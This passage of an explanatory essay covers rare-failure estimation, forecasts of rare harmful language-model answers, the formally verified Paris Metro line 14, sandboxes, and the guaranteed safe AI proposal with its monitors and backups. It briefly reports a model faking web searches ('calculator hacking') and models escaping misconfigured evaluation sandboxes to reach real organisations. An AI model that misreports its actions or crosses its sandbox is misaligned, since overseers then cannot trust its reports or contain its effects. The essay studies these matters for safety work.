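A simulator can produce rare conditions on demand. Suppose an aircraft meets a violent gust in one landing out of 10,000, and one in ten such landings fails. The failure probability is then one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated landings would probably contain no failure. Now let the simulator include a gust in half of the landings. About 500 of the 10,000 will fail, but gusts are 5,000 times more common than in reality, so each failure counts only 1/5,000. The estimate is

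500 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

This method, called importance sampling, weights each simulated failure s by P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is its probability in normal operation and Q(s) is its probability in the altered simulation.

Choosing Q is harder when nobody knows which conditions cause failures. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem for a system that detects runways. Their program builds a statistical approximation of where the system fails, which it uses to choose the next simulation. Dietterich explains that the program combines three aims: to explore conditions that are likely in operation but still uncertain, to locate the boundaries of the failure regions, and to sample inside them. In total, 57.2 per cent of its simulations fell in failure regions, compared with 0.6 per cent for ordinary random sampling. It estimated the failure probability at 5.8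 in 1,000.

The two methods agree here because the failure is common enough for random sampling to find. Checking a one-in-a-billion failure this way would take too many samples to be practical. The estimate would then depend on P. If real gusts were ten times more common than the model assumed, the true risk in the landing example would be ten times the estimate.

Searching for failures without this weighting does not give a failure rate. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that alters the paths of other road users to cause trouble for a self-driving system. It increased collisions by 376 per cent, and retraining on the new cases reduced collisions to 17.7 per cent of cases. The method is good for finding weaknesses, but he notes that the collision rate is much higher than in normal driving.

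Both kinds of search are limited to what the simulator can represent. If a runway simulator doesn't include worn paint or standing water, no choice of Q will produce a failure caused by either. The method covers many unpleasant surprises by combining known conditions in rare ways, but it doesn't cover ontological gaps such as these missing conditions.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

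Language models, the programs behind chatbots, receive billions of queries a day, so their developers also need to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Unlike a car company, they can put the same query to a model thousands of times and measure how often it gives a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. They use results from a small test to forecast how high p will be for the most dangerous query in a large deployment.

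Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities p in the test and fits a straight line to −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries. If p is written as one in 10ᵏ, the line implies that k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds one time in 10⁸, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is an exponent of 4.5, or about one in 32,000. For 100,000 queries, it is about one in 2,400.

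Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with a factor of 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so some of the other errors must have been very large. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. In most of these tests, they forecast the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer, because that probability takes little computation to calculate.

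Ten values are a small basis for a forecast, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) found that small samples can mislead in a related problem, estimating how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores is. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the tail-shape parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the change was only 0.009. The small samples had passed a standard test of fit. Jones and colleagues assume the tail's shape instead of estimating it, so this result does not refute their method, but a few unusual queries can also shift their line.

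Measuring each probability by repetition takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. In one case, an ordinary rewording of the prompt raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

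Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries from a 30 per cent sample. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of questions already in the sample, and their effects are easier to predict than those of new questions.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that extreme-value forecasts of its risk become more accurate. The training uses a risk score only when doing so would lower the score, which prevents the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

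*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI researchers' forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, each for one type of misbehaviour in one release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

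The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how software tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users wrote. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

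They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found none above their detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 conversations without a failure. They acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Such a failure would appear about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

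### When tomorrow differs from the test

Each of these estimates assumes that future miles, events or queries resemble those in the test. Suppose a car drives a million miles without a failure, 1,000 of them in snow. The rule of three gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles for that mix of conditions. For snow alone, the limit is three per 1,000 miles, or one in 333. If the company then moves the same car north, where a tenth of its driving is in snow, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in about 3,300 miles, a hundred times the original limit.

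Waymo's data so far contain no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar point about the roads Waymo drives on, which are all urban and mapped in advance. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers' rate of serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A company can correct for such differences when it knows about them and has enough miles in each condition, but not for a condition it has never recorded.

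A system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would invalidate the million-mile estimate even on the same roads. They expect powerful AI systems to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that engineers should assume the distribution will shift.

Near misses can give earlier warning of such a shift than crashes do, because they are more common. Dietterich recommends counting them, along with other anomalies, as evidence of new kinds of failure before anyone gets hurt. Some near misses are hard to recognise. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car passes at the required distance of 2 m, its log will show no problem. He proposes using causal models to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put.

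For an event that affects a whole city, such as a power cut, the relevant count is the number of events rather than the number of miles driven. Hundreds of cars in the same power cut provide only one trial of how the fleet copes. If a fleet has handled ten power cuts without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure in the next is 26 per cent, however many miles its cars drove during them. Even this bound assumes that the next power cut will be like the previous ten.

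## Paris Metro line 14: changing the environment to fit the model

A clean record is little evidence of how a system will handle new conditions, but an operator can sometimes prevent those conditions from arising. Line 14 of the Paris Metro, also called Météor, opened without drivers on 15 October 1998. Its builders proved properties of the safety software and enclosed the line so that few of the events missing from the proof could happen. The closed-world assumption, which is reckless for a rowboat, is far more reasonable on a track where the railway controls what enters.

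### From specification to code

The software's main job is to prevent collisions. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how it does this. The track consists of blocks, each of which may hold only one train. Computers beside the line work out which blocks are occupied, using electrical circuits in the track, optical barriers and the positions that trains report. The computers then send each automatic train a target, a point it must not pass.

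Matra Transport International wrote the software for RATP, the metro's public operator, using Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method. The developer first writes an abstract description of what the program may do and proves that it has the required properties. The developer then replaces this description with more and more detailed versions, until a tool can translate the last one into an ordinary programming language, in this case Ada. Each replacement is called a refinement, and the developer must prove that the new version does only what the old one allowed.

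A simplified example shows one such step. A train is in block n of a line with N blocks, and F is the set of free blocks. The abstract version has a single operation:

choose any t from n to N such that blocks n + 1 to t all belong to F

This defines a safe target without explaining how to find one. The refinement stores F as a list of flags, where f(i) = 1 means that block i is free, and finds t with a loop:

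t := n

while t < N and f(t + 1) = 1, do t := t + 1

At the start t equals n, so no occupied block can lie between the train and its target. Each pass adds one block, whose flag the program has just tested. The loop must end, because N − t shrinks by one with each pass. The final t is therefore a target that the abstract version allowed.

In the bracket notation used earlier for the braking robot, the obligation is

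I ∧ J → [T]⟨S⟩ J

Here S is the old operation, T is its replacement, and I is the invariant of the old version. J links the two versions by requiring that f(i) = 1 exactly when i belongs to F, and that t is the same in both. The formula means that whatever the new operation does, the old one could have produced a matching result.

A tool called Atelier B generates these proof obligations automatically. For line 14, Boulanger and Gallardo count 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines of B, which produced 27,800 obligations. The developers proved all of them. The application and its data came to 150,000 lines of Ada.

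### A good record, and who reports it

According to the usual account, nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proofs were complete. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that "not a single malfunction" had occurred since 1998. In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), CLEARSY claims over 25 years of reliability and quotes an RATP official who in 1998 called the software almost perfect at the first attempt. CLEARSY distributes Atelier B, so it has a commercial interest in this account.

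RATP's own validation team, which worked in parallel with the manufacturer's, did find problems. It ran more than 5,000 tests, and Boulanger and Gallardo report that it raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies across three versions of the safety-critical software. The developers corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final release. The anomaly count doesn't separate proved code from the rest, so it doesn't refute the claim about bugs after the proof. But the findings fit the pattern in other verified software, where many problems lie in the specifications and in the parts around the proof.

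Matra proved that its generic code is correct for any line whose data meet certain conditions. The data describe the blocks, the points, the lengths of the trains and so on, and a wrong entry could void the guarantee for the real track even though every proof was still valid. To check the data, RATP reversed the process that generated each computer's data and compared the result with the original description of the line. This alone revealed a great many errors. A second tool tested safety properties of the data case by case, and found both real problems and some acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

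The original system's record has also ended. According to RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2025), the line got a new automatic pilot in 2024, when it was growing to three times its original length. The old system's record does not automatically apply to the new one. Suppose the old system ran for 25 years, or 219,000 hours, without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, we could then be 95 per cent confident only that such failures occur less than once in 73,000 hours. Counting 20 trains separately would raise the figure to about 1.5 million train-hours, still far short of a billion.

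### Barriers and the events they remove

In the collision software, a block is either free or occupied by a train, with no state for a person on the track. On a conventional line, the driver can partly make up for this by looking ahead. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), an international standard for driverless urban trains, sets requirements to compensate for the driver's absence and applies only to trains on an exclusive guideway. The table shows how line 14's enclosure supports the software's model.

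| Barrier | Assumption it makes true | Events it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel without level crossings | Only the railway's own vehicles use the track | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians crossing |
| Platform doors | Passengers are on a platform or in a train | Falls, suicide attempts, people fetching dropped objects |
| Controlled access to the tunnel | Only authorised staff enter | Trespassers, pickpockets escaping along the track |
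| Central power cut-off | No train draws power and no conductor is live while people are on the track | Electrocution, a train setting off towards them |

Unlike the other three, the power cut-off works only after somebody has learned of an intrusion. A moving train also needs its brakes to stop, since it keeps rolling without power.

Platform doors need a check of their own. CLEARSY (2025) describes relays that combine the states of all the doors along a platform:

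platform closed = door 1 locked ∧ door 2 locked ∧ … ∧ door k locked

The train may leave only when this signal is true, so one faulty contact can hold up the line. Suppose a platform has 20 doors, and each door's contact wrongly shows it as open once in 100,000 departures. A false alarm then holds a train about once in 5,000 departures. With 500 departures a day from each of 18 platforms, that happens nearly twice a day somewhere on the line.

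RATP had reasons to want the doors even on lines with drivers. Foot (2000), in *Des mots et des morts dans le métro*, a study of RATP's internal documents, reports 1,155 suicide attempts on the network from 1995 to 1999. According to a 1989 document, full-height doors would protect the metro against suicides, intruders in the tunnel and people climbing down to the track, and would stop departing trains from dragging passengers. Passengers caused nearly half of all lost train-kilometres. The same document put the estimated financial return on the doors at 4 per cent in 1986 and over 11 per cent in 1987, without counting savings on drivers' wages. Foot asks why RATP then installed the doors only on the new driverless line. One argument in the documents is specific to driverless trains. Without a driver to look, it is harder to check that the track is clear after an intrusion.

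In *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* (2008), Dunant, then the line's director, credits its improved safety to devices such as the platform doors, not to automation itself. This seems right, because without the doors, the software could have kept the trains apart, as proved, while one of them ran over somebody who had fallen from a platform.

### What still gets in

The doors remove some dangers but create a new one, because a person can get caught between the closed platform doors and the closed train doors. RATP has converted line 4 to driverless operation, and there it lights this space and narrows it with guides. Where a risk remains, detectors keep the train from moving if someone is in the space. A designer who deleted "person near the track" from the model after installing the doors would have missed this case.

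Train doors can also close on a coat or a bag strap. RATP Dev's *Présentation et REX sur le dispositif d'anti-entraînement sur le métro de Lyon* describes pressure-sensitive strips on each door leaf of Lyon metro trains. If a passenger pulls at something trapped, the strip's electrical resistance changes and the emergency brake comes on. The automatic pilot keeps the brake on until staff have checked the door, by camera or from the platform, and sent a command to restart. The Cruise car in San Francisco had no rule that kept it stopped until a person had checked it. The Lyon device works only until the train has left the station.

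No enclosure can prevent all unsafe passenger behaviour. RATP attributes five to ten serious accidents a year on its rail network to inattention, and warns people against standing near the platform edge, stepping onto the tracks for a lost object and blocking the doors. Full-height platform doors prevent the first two but not the third, and they add a second set of doors that people can block.

Water also gets in, and Dunant mentions crews who continually plug leaks because the underground structures are not watertight. A part can still fall off a train onto the track, or a maintenance worker can leave a tool there. IEC (2009) includes wayside obstacle detection and intrusion detection among its safeguards, which would make little sense if closing the guideway always kept it clear.

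The railway also breaks the closure on purpose. When a train fails between stations, the nearest supervisor enters the tunnel and drives the train by hand. Dunant reports that some colleagues call these supervisors "galopeurs" (gallopers), and that unofficial records exist for the fastest response. Such a rescue violates the usual assumptions that nobody is in the tunnel and that no train is under manual control. The software was designed for mixed traffic, but Boulanger and Gallardo note that a manually driven train can pass a stop signal. The railway therefore needs rules for breaking the closure and for confirming that the tunnel is clear before automatic service resumes.

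### Enveloping

In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) uses "enveloping" to mean adapting an environment to a machine's limited abilities. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, a closed box in which a person puts plates in racks, so it does not have to recognise them on a crowded table. Factories have long arranged whole buildings around their robots in the same way.

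Many warehouses do this with mobile robots, which carry shelves around inside a fenced area while people pick goods at its edge. Opening a gate in the fence can stop the robots. The fence makes the assumption that nobody is in their path true, so the robots don't need to predict how a child will move. But a fence would not have helped the braking robot on the wet floor, because water spilled inside it makes the floor just as slippery.

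Today's robotaxis only partly fit Floridi's 2011 argument that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings had become more suitable for machines. Waymo's cars depend on detailed maps and stay within chosen areas, but their software had to become good enough to handle the pedestrians, roadworks and double-parked vans of ordinary streets. Floridi also warns that enveloping, or adapting an environment to machines, can force people to adapt to the machines too. Passengers have to do little more than wait behind platform doors, but pedestrians would have to adapt much more if every pavement were fenced.

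### A boundary that exists only on paper

A self-driving car's operational design domain (ODD) specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may operate. Unlike an enclosure, it does not keep hazards out, so a car whose ODD excludes ice may still encounter ice on the road. The operator is meant to stop using the car outside the ODD, and this restriction is useful only if somebody or something detects that the car is about to leave it.

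Such an exit takes time. Suppose a car on a freeway may not drive in heavy rain. Its sensors need 20 seconds to recognise the rain, and the next safe place to stop is 2 km ahead, which is 80 seconds away at 25 m/s. The car needs

warning time > detection time + time to reach safety = 20 + 80 = 100 seconds

If the car can only detect heavy rain once the rain has started, it will drive outside its domain for 80 seconds, even though its designers anticipated heavy rain. The designers can use forecasts, make the car able to drive a short distance in heavy rain, or keep it off roads without places to stop.

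A condition is harder to detect if nobody listed it in advance. Dietterich says a safety system must detect departures from the operational design domain (ODD), among other things. He recommends safety margins around known hazards, with sensors that report when the system enters a margin. He also says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. The ODD itself can be incomplete, as it was for Uber's car in Tempe.

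A platform door stops people whether or not a camera recognises them. The railway must still detect when the door is open or broken, but this is a much smaller problem than recognising everything that could come through it.

### Why streets are harder to enclose

Closure suits a metro partly because a metro needs most of it anyway. According to Dunant, civil engineering for a new line costs about ten times as much as the trains, which cost about ten times as much as automation and signalling. Automation and signalling therefore account for less than 1 per cent of the total. In 2008, line 14 carried 450,000 passengers a day through nine stations, so each set of platform doors protected many people.

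Converting an old line is more disruptive. In its 2025 brochure, RATP counts 13,500 separate pieces of work on line 1, mostly at night, and 1,062 platform doors on line 4. It also reports that line 1's regularity rose from 79 to 98 per cent. Dunant's figures suggest a smaller benefit, since he put line 14's regularity at 99.8 per cent, barely above that of the whole network. He and RATP may therefore be measuring different things. The saving in staff is clearer, as Dunant expected line 1 to need about 60 supervisors, compared with around 300 drivers.

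A driverless car on open streets needs no new tunnel and can take people almost to their door. But somebody can enter its path at every driveway, crossing and parked car. Fencing off a quiet street would protect few passengers per metre of fence and keep residents from using the street. So developers spend their money on sensors, prediction, testing and remote staff instead, and accept that the car will encounter some events they did not list.

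Dedicated lanes are a compromise between a closed track and an open road. Since March 2025, Japan has given self-driving trucks priority at night in one lane of a stretch of the Shin-Tomei Expressway about 100 km long. Michigan began a pilot in 2024 with roadside sensors along about 3 miles of Interstate 94. A priority lane reduces other traffic, but without a barrier any driver can still enter it. Roadside sensors can warn a vehicle about hazards beyond its own view, but they don't restrict what can enter the road. Freeways are the most promising roads for this approach because they already exclude pedestrians and have few entrances.

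### Enclosures made of software

Developers also enclose programs in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside them. *AI and the path to envelopment* extends Floridi's idea to such virtual enclosures and proposes them as an alternative to requiring AI systems to be transparent. It lists what people need to know about a system before they can enclose it: its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

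Disconnecting a test machine from the internet serves the same purpose as line 14's barriers. It ensures that the program's actions affect only that machine, as assumed, and so rules out events such as messages to strangers and changes to other people's computers. A list of permitted addresses is a weaker barrier because it works only if the list is correct and no permitted server forwards requests elsewhere. As on the metro, authorised people and deliveries still cross the barrier, for example when staff install updates or copy out results.

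In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations. Anyone who assumes that a sandboxed program cannot affect the outside world is relying on the sandbox being closed, and one wrong setting can open it without any visible sign.

Line 14 checks its platform doors before every departure. The equivalent for a sandbox is to attempt forbidden connections from inside before each run, start only if they all fail, and monitor the boundary from outside during the run in case settings change. The attempts test only the routes that somebody thought to try, so removing the network hardware gives better assurance than blocking connections with rules. The checks also have to continue when there is pressure to save money. Dietterich counts budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances that a safety system must withstand, because systems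 tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation.

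## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and the dispute over open worlds

The builders of line 14 could prove so much because they also controlled the tunnel. In a 2024 position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. They want safety guarantees for AI systems that write software, advise doctors or manage power grids, and nobody can control the surroundings of all those systems. The 17 people who wrote the paper include Seshia, who proposed choosing assumptions that a machine can check, and Halpern, who studied decision makers who haven't discovered all the actions open to them.

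### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI, which can be a black box. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally with risk limits that society has agreed on. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability of a violation, and both are relative to the world model.

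Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that a medical program never recommends more than 50 mg of a drug. To prove that the program never poisons anybody, it also needs a description of what the drug does to patients.

The definition therefore calls for a world model in which all potential future effects that matter to the specification are "modelled (and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated)". An overapproximation allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. The braking robot's model was an overapproximation on a dry floor but not on a wet one, where the robot slowed by less than the model's minimum.

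### Many models at once

In the formal definition, the world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

Here S is the set of world states, A is the set of the AI's possible actions, and O is the set of its possible observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and 𝒫 for sets of them. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of distributions over the AI's next observation and the next state.

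A set is useful when nobody knows the right probability. Suppose a person steps in front of a warehouse robot on somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent of trips, and the robot fails to stop for one such person in 1,000. The verifier uses the highest value in the range, which bounds the chance of a collision at 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000 trips. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. The model would list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof would have to hold for every possibility.

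Such caution can force a car to drive very slowly. Suppose the model allows for pedestrians stepping in any direction at up to 2 m/s, and a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must stop before anyone nearby can reach its lane. If a pedestrian is 2 m from the lane, the car has one second to stop, so it can go no faster than 7 m/s. If she is half a metre away, the limit is 1.75 m/s, which is walking pace.

Sets of distributions also don't close ontological gaps, because every distribution in the set is defined over the same states S. If S has no state for foam in the water tank, no distribution can give foam a probability. The designers could add a catch-all state, "something else happened", but if its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the verifier can prove nothing useful. If they cap it at one in a million, the guarantee holds only if that guess is right.

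### Six levels, and a specification for all possible worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
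| 4 | models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | none, with a specification that must hold in all possible worlds |

At Level 1, good average accuracy is not enough because, as Wang and colleagues note, a planner searching for the best predicted outcome can favour actions for which the model predicts better outcomes than would actually occur.

At Level 4, the simplified model has to allow for everything the detailed physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to discover by observation.

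A Level 5 guarantee would cover unknown unknowns because it holds in all possible worlds, but very little is true in all of them. One could prove that the braking robot's program outputs "brake" for every pair of inputs d and v where d is less than 0.1v + v²/4. This is a fact about the program, so it holds on any floor. But there could be no proof that the robot avoids the obstacle, because in some possible worlds the floor has no grip. Even standing still would not guarantee that the robot avoids a collision, since in other worlds something rolls into it.

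Designers can use different levels for different parts of a system, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors but not for social phenomena. A claim that a sensor reads correctly cannot hold in every world, since the lens is dirty in some of them. The suggestion makes more sense if it means proving that the system is safe whatever the sensor reports. That proof would fail for TaxiNet's aircraft, since some sequences of estimates send it off the taxiway.

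*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) contains a theorem about how allowing for more worlds limits what a guard can accept. The guard receives an observation and must decide whether to accept an event, such as a robot's next move. To be sound, the guard may accept an event only if it is acceptable in every world on the guard's list that could have produced the observation. Adding worlds to the list can therefore only reduce the events the guard may accept.

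The braking robot cannot tell floors apart while it cruises, so adding the wet floor to the list doubles the stopping distance it must allow for, and adding the ice makes it 20 times as long. If the list includes a floor with no grip, no distance is enough and the guard must block all driving. The theorem assumes that the list contains every world that can occur. A shorter list makes the robot more useful, but the guard may be unsound if the list leaves out one of those worlds.

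### If the model is wrong anyway

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" doesn't rely on the world model staying correct. It assumes that conditions will shift and recommends monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate. If such signs appear, the AI hands over to a trustworthy backup. For a self-driving car, the backup would have its own world model with weaker assumptions and a smaller set of safety rules.

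They also give a formula for doubt about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, the formula gives at least 96.5 per cent for an hour and 42 per cent for a day. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every modelling error as a violation, but it requires a value for ε, which the proof does not supply.

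They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier because it covers fewer steps. But 24 consecutive one-hour deployments have the same 42 per cent bound as a full day, unless somebody checks between deployments whether the model still fits.

### Is the world too complex to model?

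Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody could build an accurate enough model, and offer three replies. The first is that a model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. This works for doubts that somebody can express as a range or a probability.

They also argue that an AI could only pose a serious danger if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI might have such a model in a form no human can audit, and the proposal requires one that people can trust. The paper itself expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

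The best reply from defenders of guaranteed safe AI is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A company that relies on test drives, for example, assumes that future road conditions will resemble past ones, but may never write this down. However, this is only an argument for proofs over other methods, and it provides no evidence that the assumptions behind any particular proof are true.

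### Dietterich's objection

Dietterich wrote in an online exchange about a post on provably safe self-driving cars that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because the proof would need a perfect measure of the system's own ignorance, which is impossible.

Dietterich separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation within familiar conditions, and he considers the problem of measuring it solved. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, including about things the system has never encountered. To detect such things, a perception system needs internal features that distinguish the unfamiliar from the familiar. Standard methods can detect them if the system has those features, but he believes nobody can guarantee that it does. The results on learning from known images alone also support this view.

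The post's author agreed with the general claim but denied that it refutes the narrower claim that engineers can design cars that do not cause accidents. He compared this to secure software, where programmers can prove that code has no buffer overflows even though no proof will stop an employee from giving a password to a persuasive caller. He thought that insisting they solve the password problem first would sabotage progress on buffer overflows.

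The comparison is fair up to a point, since a proof can rule out one cause of harm without ruling out others. But a car must detect a person in the road to avoid hitting her, so even the narrower claim depends on perception. An engineer can list "the detector misses no pedestrian" as an assumption, as the designers of the underwater vehicle did for obstacles.

Dietterich then suggested a new name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how much they could reduce them. The author liked the idea so much that he renamed his post.

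Shrinking assumptions is a good goal, but progress is better measured by how likely each assumption is to fail, and how much harm would follow, than by the number of assumptions. The single assumption "the detector misses no pedestrian" may fail every day, while twenty assumptions about the wiring may hold for years.

A dispute about method remains. The author supports infra-Bayesian research, which studies how to reason well even when the truth is not among the hypotheses under consideration. Like the 2024 proposal, it uses sets of probability distributions. A system that reasons this way needs a set wide enough to contain the truth, not a perfect measure of its own ignorance. But somebody still has to judge whether the set is wide enough, and the unawareness theorem shows why they can suspect that something is missing without being able to say what.

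### A proof about the wrong computer

In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, object to relying on proofs. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program cannot change a memory cell it isn't allowed to write to. But it can disturb that cell by very rapidly changing the cells on either side. An attacker could therefore get in even if a proof based on the diagram was valid.

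Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this problem in their 2024 proposal. They mention that hackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, and they recommend building up from simple components, with proofs based on physics and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. A model of memory that included the electrical effect of one cell on its neighbours could represent rowhammer. That would close one gap, but protection against the next attack of this type would again depend on whether the physical model includes the effect it exploits.

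A better hardware model would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because they are not asking for proof. They think a proof that a superintelligence will behave well is probably impossible in principle, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They object that current methods produce AI systems whose drives relate only loosely to what their operators intended, which makes disaster the default outcome.

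### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI that would help people model an application, check another AI's behaviour against the model, and keep that AI within agreed limits. Because every proof would depend on the models, teams of humans would audit them.

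The plan addressed missing concepts in two ways. First, its researchers would develop a "meta-ontology", a general language in which people and AI systems could describe new kinds of things, rather than a fixed list of kinds. This makes it easier to add foam to a model of a water tank once somebody has thought of it. Second, early applications had to be "known in principle", which ruled out fields where scientists lack a solid understanding or cannot take detailed enough measurements.

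Dalrymple also wanted run-time checks on the quantities that a safety proof depends on, to detect when the real environment diverged from the model. If verification of the main controller failed, a backup would take over. The backup would perform worse but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of these applications, one of which would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid.

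In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled an £18 million award for specialised machine learning shortly before applications closed. The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA also dropped the next funding round for physical applications such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, faster progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

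Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over as director in spring 2026. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as part of the agency's usual practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and wants to make society more resilient instead, beginning with cybersecurity. One precedent is HACMS, a US defence programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers and ran on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

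ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. A further call, in its *Safeguarded AI* programme, opened on 4 September 2026. The call is for software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", wording close to the label Dietterich suggested. A separate team will attack each system.

Proofs suit software better than they suit a street, because software's designers decide which instructions exist. But a threat model lists what an attacker can do, and a real attacker, unlike a natural hazard such as rain, will look for something that is not on the list. The attacking team therefore tests the assumptions as well as the code, although it too can only try what it thinks of.

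The plan still includes run-time checks, which Ammann describes as an added layer of defence that compares incoming observations with the mathematical model and alerts people to anomalies that could affect safety. For physical systems, she envisages a certified combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, similar to the Simplex architecture. These are still goals, and her thesis contains no results on how many departures from a model such checks detect or how often they raise false alarms.

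She also expects that as AI systems take over more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Humans will have to audit those carefully, and the programme is developing tools that show them hidden assumptions and counterexamples. If the tools make proofs easier to produce, a mistaken assumption could affect many more proofs than before.

### Disagreements that a new name would not settle

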